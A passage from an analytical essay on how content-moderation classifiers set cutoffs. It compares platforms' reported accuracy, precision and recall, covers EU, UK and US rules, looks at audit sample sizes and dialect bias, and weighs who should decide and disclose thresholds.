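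For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. These figures appear in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compares the reports of eight large platforms. By these figures, about one automatic removal in 25 was wrong, and the automated tools found about half of the violations. The accuracy figure looks perfect only because violations are rare.

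If all three figures describe the same set of posts, a reader can also work out the false positive rate. The share of decisions that are wrong is

1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

where π is the base rate. If Facebook rounded its accuracy up from at least 99.5%, then π is at most about 1%, and Chouldechova's identity gives a false positive rate of at most about 0.02%. The same calculation for other platforms has strange results.

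| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% | at most 0.02% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | about 60% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

TikTok probably tested its tools on videos already flagged as suspicious, hardly any of which were harmless, since it surely doesn't remove 60% of all harmless videos. On YouTube's figures, a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. The figures may be averages over several tools. A ranking of the platforms by these numbers would mostly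 reflect differences in their test sets.

The reports contain even less information about cutoffs. A high cutoff would produce Facebook's high precision and low recall, but so could a weak model or unusually difficult content. Instagram's reported precision (97%) and recall (73%) were both higher. Moving a cutoff normally raises one and lowers the other, so the two services probably differ in content, models or how Meta measured them.

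Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Even a complete table would omit Arabic and Turkish, which many people in Europe write, because they are not official EU languages. It would also combine every dialect of a language in one row, so AAE would have no figure separate from other English.

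Temporary changes are hard to see as well. Each report covers six months, so a cutoff that a platform lowered for three weeks would barely affect the totals. Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and the eight platforms sent 630 million records for the half-year. A researcher could look there for a sudden jump in automated removals. But Facebook marked none of its records as fully automated, although it reported extensive automation elsewhere, and X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days. Even with perfect records, a jump could result from either a lower cutoff or more abuse.

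TikTok has since reported removing about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If its precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals were mistakes, but the report doesn't show whose uploads they were.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and policing. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their developers must state that level in the instructions for use. The technical file must cover accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom customers will use the system.

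These duties would give an auditor much of the information missing from the platform reports, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to write down how bad a false positive is compared with a miss. Developers must show the technical file to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Ordinary comment moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so most toxicity classifiers fall outside these rules.

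The duties are also not yet in force. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying the Act, and the amendment that followed took effect in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

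### Ofcom's codes and the equality duty

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Its codes of practice on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025, recommend that some services use software to match images against known child sexual abuse material and configure it to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In setting this balance, a service should consider the risk of such material appearing and how well it can catch false positives.

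The codes thus treat the setting as a decision that someone has to make and defend, but they leave the balance to each service and set no maximum error rate for any group. The Act requires Ofcom to consider a technology's "accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias" before recommending it. That requirement matters more for language classifiers than for software that detects copies of known images. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed recommending automated detection for more kinds of illegal and harmful content.

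Under the Equality Act 2010, British public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live facial recognition. The force lost because it had never checked whether the software had "an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex". The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought that understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. They also did not consider it enough that officers checked each match.

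The court did not find that the software was biased, and the equality duty does not require any particular cutoff. A police force that measures a gap between groups, considers it seriously and keeps its old cutoff may have complied. The police chiefs who restored a lower cutoff for database searches in 2024 had test results, which South Wales Police lacked. It is arguable whether they gave those results due regard, because they did not establish how many correct matches they had missed with the higher cutoff.

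The duty covers public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so it doesn't apply to a platform's ordinary moderation. In March 2026 the ICO called on all police forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist.

### American rules on job tests

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion tests, address cutoffs more directly than most later rules on algorithms. Under the guidelines, a cutoff score should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer defending a test that disadvantages a group must also describe how it determined the cutoff.

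A weakness of the guidelines, though, is that an employer can avoid suspicion just by making the same test easier to pass. Agencies generally treat a test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. In Scanlan's earlier example, lowering the pass mark raises that ratio from 0.79, just under four fifths, to 0.92.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. The guidelines support claims of disparate impact, which allege that a neutral rule harms one group more than another and do not require proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive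 its funding, which include many police forces.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims against employers under the Civil Rights Act. But a worker who sues needs evidence about the cutoff, and the employer usually holds it. With less help from federal investigators, the worker depends more on what the employer wrote down.

### What a record of the decision would contain

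Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a procedure that platforms could borrow. ClinGuard is proposed software that checks an AI assistant's actions in a hospital before they are carried out, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. In some checks, if a confidence score is below the cutoff, the software sends the action back for revision or passes the case to a person. The default cutoff is 0.9, which Wu and colleagues treat as a cautious starting point.

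The hospital first runs the system in shadow mode, recording what the software would have decided without acting on it. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who didn't design the workflow judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff. The hospital records any disagreements among them as a sign that the rule is unclear. The person responsible for the workflow then picks a cutoff by weighing unnecessary alerts against missed problems, and writes down the reason. A safety and operations board must approve any change, and the software rejects values outside a range declared in advance.

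If clinicians override too many alerts, the hospital returns the cutoff to shadow mode for another review. It also starts the process again for a new AI model or policy. For every cutoff, the hospital records the value, the permitted range, the sample clinicians judged, the reason, the approver's name and the date of the last calibration.

Wu and colleagues have tested their system only on stored records, so there is no evidence yet that it makes care safer. The calibration steps involve clinicians but no patients. To account for dialect, a platform would need to add error rates for each dialect and the views of people who write in it. A record for the invented site with a score shift, described in the earlier sections, might look like this:

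| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | Send English comments that score 1.5 or more to a reviewer; model version 4 |
| Errors at this cutoff | FPR: 6.7% for SAE, 15.9% for AAE. FNR: 30.9% for SAE, 15.9% for AAE |
| Errors at the main alternative, 2.0 | FPR: 2.3% for SAE, 6.7% for AAE. FNR: 50.0% for SAE, 30.9% for AAE |
| Cost ratio implied | A false flag is 1/7 as bad as a miss in SAE and 1/19 as bad in AAE |
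| Evidence | A random sample of posts in each dialect, labelled by people who read it |
| Consulted | Moderators and a paid panel of AAE speakers, with their objections attached |
| Approved by | A named manager |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the model, the policy or the penalty for a flag changes |

The row for the cost ratio may be the most useful because it shows that, under "1.5 for everyone", a wrongly flagged AAE post counts for little more than a third as much as a wrongly flagged SAE post. A manager could easily approve the setting on its own because it sounds fair, but would find it harder to sign a document that states this difference. The manager would have to change the setting, fix the model or explain the difference.

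ClinGuard's reviewers look at extra cases near the cutoff, which is a good way to learn what a borderline score means. But borderline cases are harder than average, so the raw error rate in such a sample would be too high. An auditor has to weight the cases back to their real proportions before calculating a false positive rate.

### How many posts an audit needs

A few hundred posts are often far too few. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number needed to detect a difference between two groups. For two false positive rates f₁ and f₂, with equal numbers of posts in each dialect, it becomes

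harmless posts per dialect = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling an FPR of 1% from one of 2% requires 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 harmless posts in each dialect.

| True false positive rates | Harmless posts needed per dialect |
|---|---|
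| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The rate doubles in every row, but when mistakes are rarer, an auditor needs more posts to find enough of them to compare. With 300 posts per dialect, an auditor would detect the difference between 1% and 2% only about one time in six. That difference quadruples the risk of suspension in the earlier three-strike example.

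These numbers understate the work. If 5% of posts are harmful, raters have to label about 2,400 posts in each dialect to get 2,300 harmless ones. If one post in ten is in AAE and nobody knows which, they have to look through about 24,000 to find enough in AAE. Several posts by one writer also provide less information than the same number by different writers. With ten posts per writer and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on a writer's posts, the requirement rises from 2,300 harmless posts to about 4,400.

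A volunteer-run forum couldn't afford this and would have to rely on tests by its vendor or by a university.

Someone must also decide whether to presume a model fair or unfair when the evidence is thin. Singh and colleagues set up their test for an outside auditor, who assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise. They note that a company checking its own model might instead require proof that it is fair. A small test can't prove much either way, so the starting assumption decides the outcome. If the law presumes fairness, a company has little reason to pay for a large test.

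The audit by Subasi and Chudziak had only 12 harmless videos in its smallest language group, so by their own simulation it had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they saw. For that chance to reach 80%, the group's true false positive rate would have had to be between 45% and 50%. A company could honestly report "no significant difference" from such a test while wrongly flagging a third of a group's harmless videos.

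### Who should decide

The vendor that built the model usually knows the most about it. The vendor can test the model on many dialect groups at once, and will notice if a new version gives higher scores than the last. But it doesn't know how much abuse a particular site receives or how that site handles flagged posts.

The organisation that runs the system knows these things, and it can change the consequences of a flag as well as the cutoff. If it makes the decision, users also know whom to blame. But its interests are a problem, because abuse that stays up can lead to bad press and lost advertising, while usually only the comment's author notices when a comment is wrongly hidden. Most of the harm from a false positive therefore falls on the author, who has no part in the decision.

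A regulator could protect those people, and it answers at least indirectly to an elected parliament. It can also demand data that companies would not volunteer. The danger is that a government body that sets the cutoff for speech also decides how much lawful speech is removed along with the unlawful. A fixed cutoff would also be easy to get around. If a law required a cutoff of 0.8, a vendor could rescale its scores so that 0.8 flagged as many or as few posts as it liked. A limit on error rates would be harder to get around, provided the regulator also specified the test used to measure them.

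Speakers of a dialect have the best claim to be heard on where the cutoff is set, because they know what the words mean and are harmed by both false flags and missed abuse. But AAE has many millions of speakers, who differ in age, region and politics, and a panel of twelve would not represent them all. Some will want fewer false flags and others more protection from abuse. A panel would still be better than an engineer at labeling borderline posts and explaining how much each kind of mistake hurts.

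Individual users could also set cutoffs for themselves. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns ten cutoffs for each user, covering insults, violence and other kinds of harm. A new user starts with the median cutoffs of all users. Flagging a post lowers that user's cutoffs, and leaving a severe post unflagged raises them. The system was up to 32% more accurate than methods that treat everyone alike. Personal cutoffs respect differences in what people want to see, and nobody else loses access to a post because one reader dislikes it.

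Personal cutoffs don't solve the dialect problem, because they are applied to scores from a language model. If the model scores AAE too high, AAE posts will disappear from many readers' feeds at once. The learning rule can also adjust a cutoff too much. If a new user flags a rude but peaceful post that has a violence score of zero, the user's cutoff for violence falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, although the post gave no information about the user's tolerance for violence. And a platform still needs a common cutoff for threats and other content that it won't show to anyone.

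The organisation that runs the system should probably set the cutoff, because it can change the outcome and users can hold it responsible, but it shouldn't decide alone. The vendor would have to supply error rates for each group at a range of cutoffs, and speakers of the dialect would have to help with the labels and with deciding how to weigh false positives against false negatives. A regulator could check the record and limit the error rates. Small sites would need a simpler version, perhaps a choice between two or three settings that a vendor had tested and explained plainly.

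### Objections to disclosure

A published cutoff is of little use to spammers who cannot see how their messages score. Platforms often argue that abusers would exploit it. If a site removes comments scoring 0.8 or more, a spammer who can see the scores could reword a message until it scores 0.79. But where a commercial service provides scores, abusers can experiment already, and Hartmann and colleagues sent five million test queries without access to any vendor's model.

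Error rates are safer to publish than cutoffs and more useful to users, but some can help abusers. If a platform published a miss rate like the 77% that Sabadin and colleagues measured for one model in Hindi written in Latin letters, abusers would know which language to use. A reasonable compromise is to publish false positive rates for every large language and dialect group, and to show miss rates and cutoffs only to auditors. Because the public wouldn't see the miss rates, the auditors would have to confirm that the platform hadn't achieved a low false positive rate by letting most abuse through.

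A better objection is that in a crisis, a platform may need to change a cutoff within hours, which is too little time to assemble a panel or label thousands of posts. But the platform could use a declared range like ClinGuard's, agreeing before a crisis how far its staff may lower a cutoff in an emergency. It could record each change as it happens, make it expire after two weeks unless a senior manager renews it, and publish the details a month or two later. Meta kept its emergency cutoffs for at least nine weeks in 2023, which was long enough to label a good sample of comments.

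Companies also call their settings trade secrets. A competitor would learn little from a false positive rate, and not much from a cutoff without the model it belongs to. *Bridges* largely rules out this excuse for public bodies in Britain, because a supplier's secrecy doesn't exempt a police force from checking for bias. A private platform could show its records to auditors under a duty of confidentiality. The public would then have to trust the result, even though the EU's very large platforms choose and pay their own auditors.

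Outside researchers could also check cutoffs, but platforms have not made this easy. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally concluded that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as counts of likes and comments. Scores and cutoffs are far more sensitive, so a rule requiring platforms to share them would probably need to carry fines.
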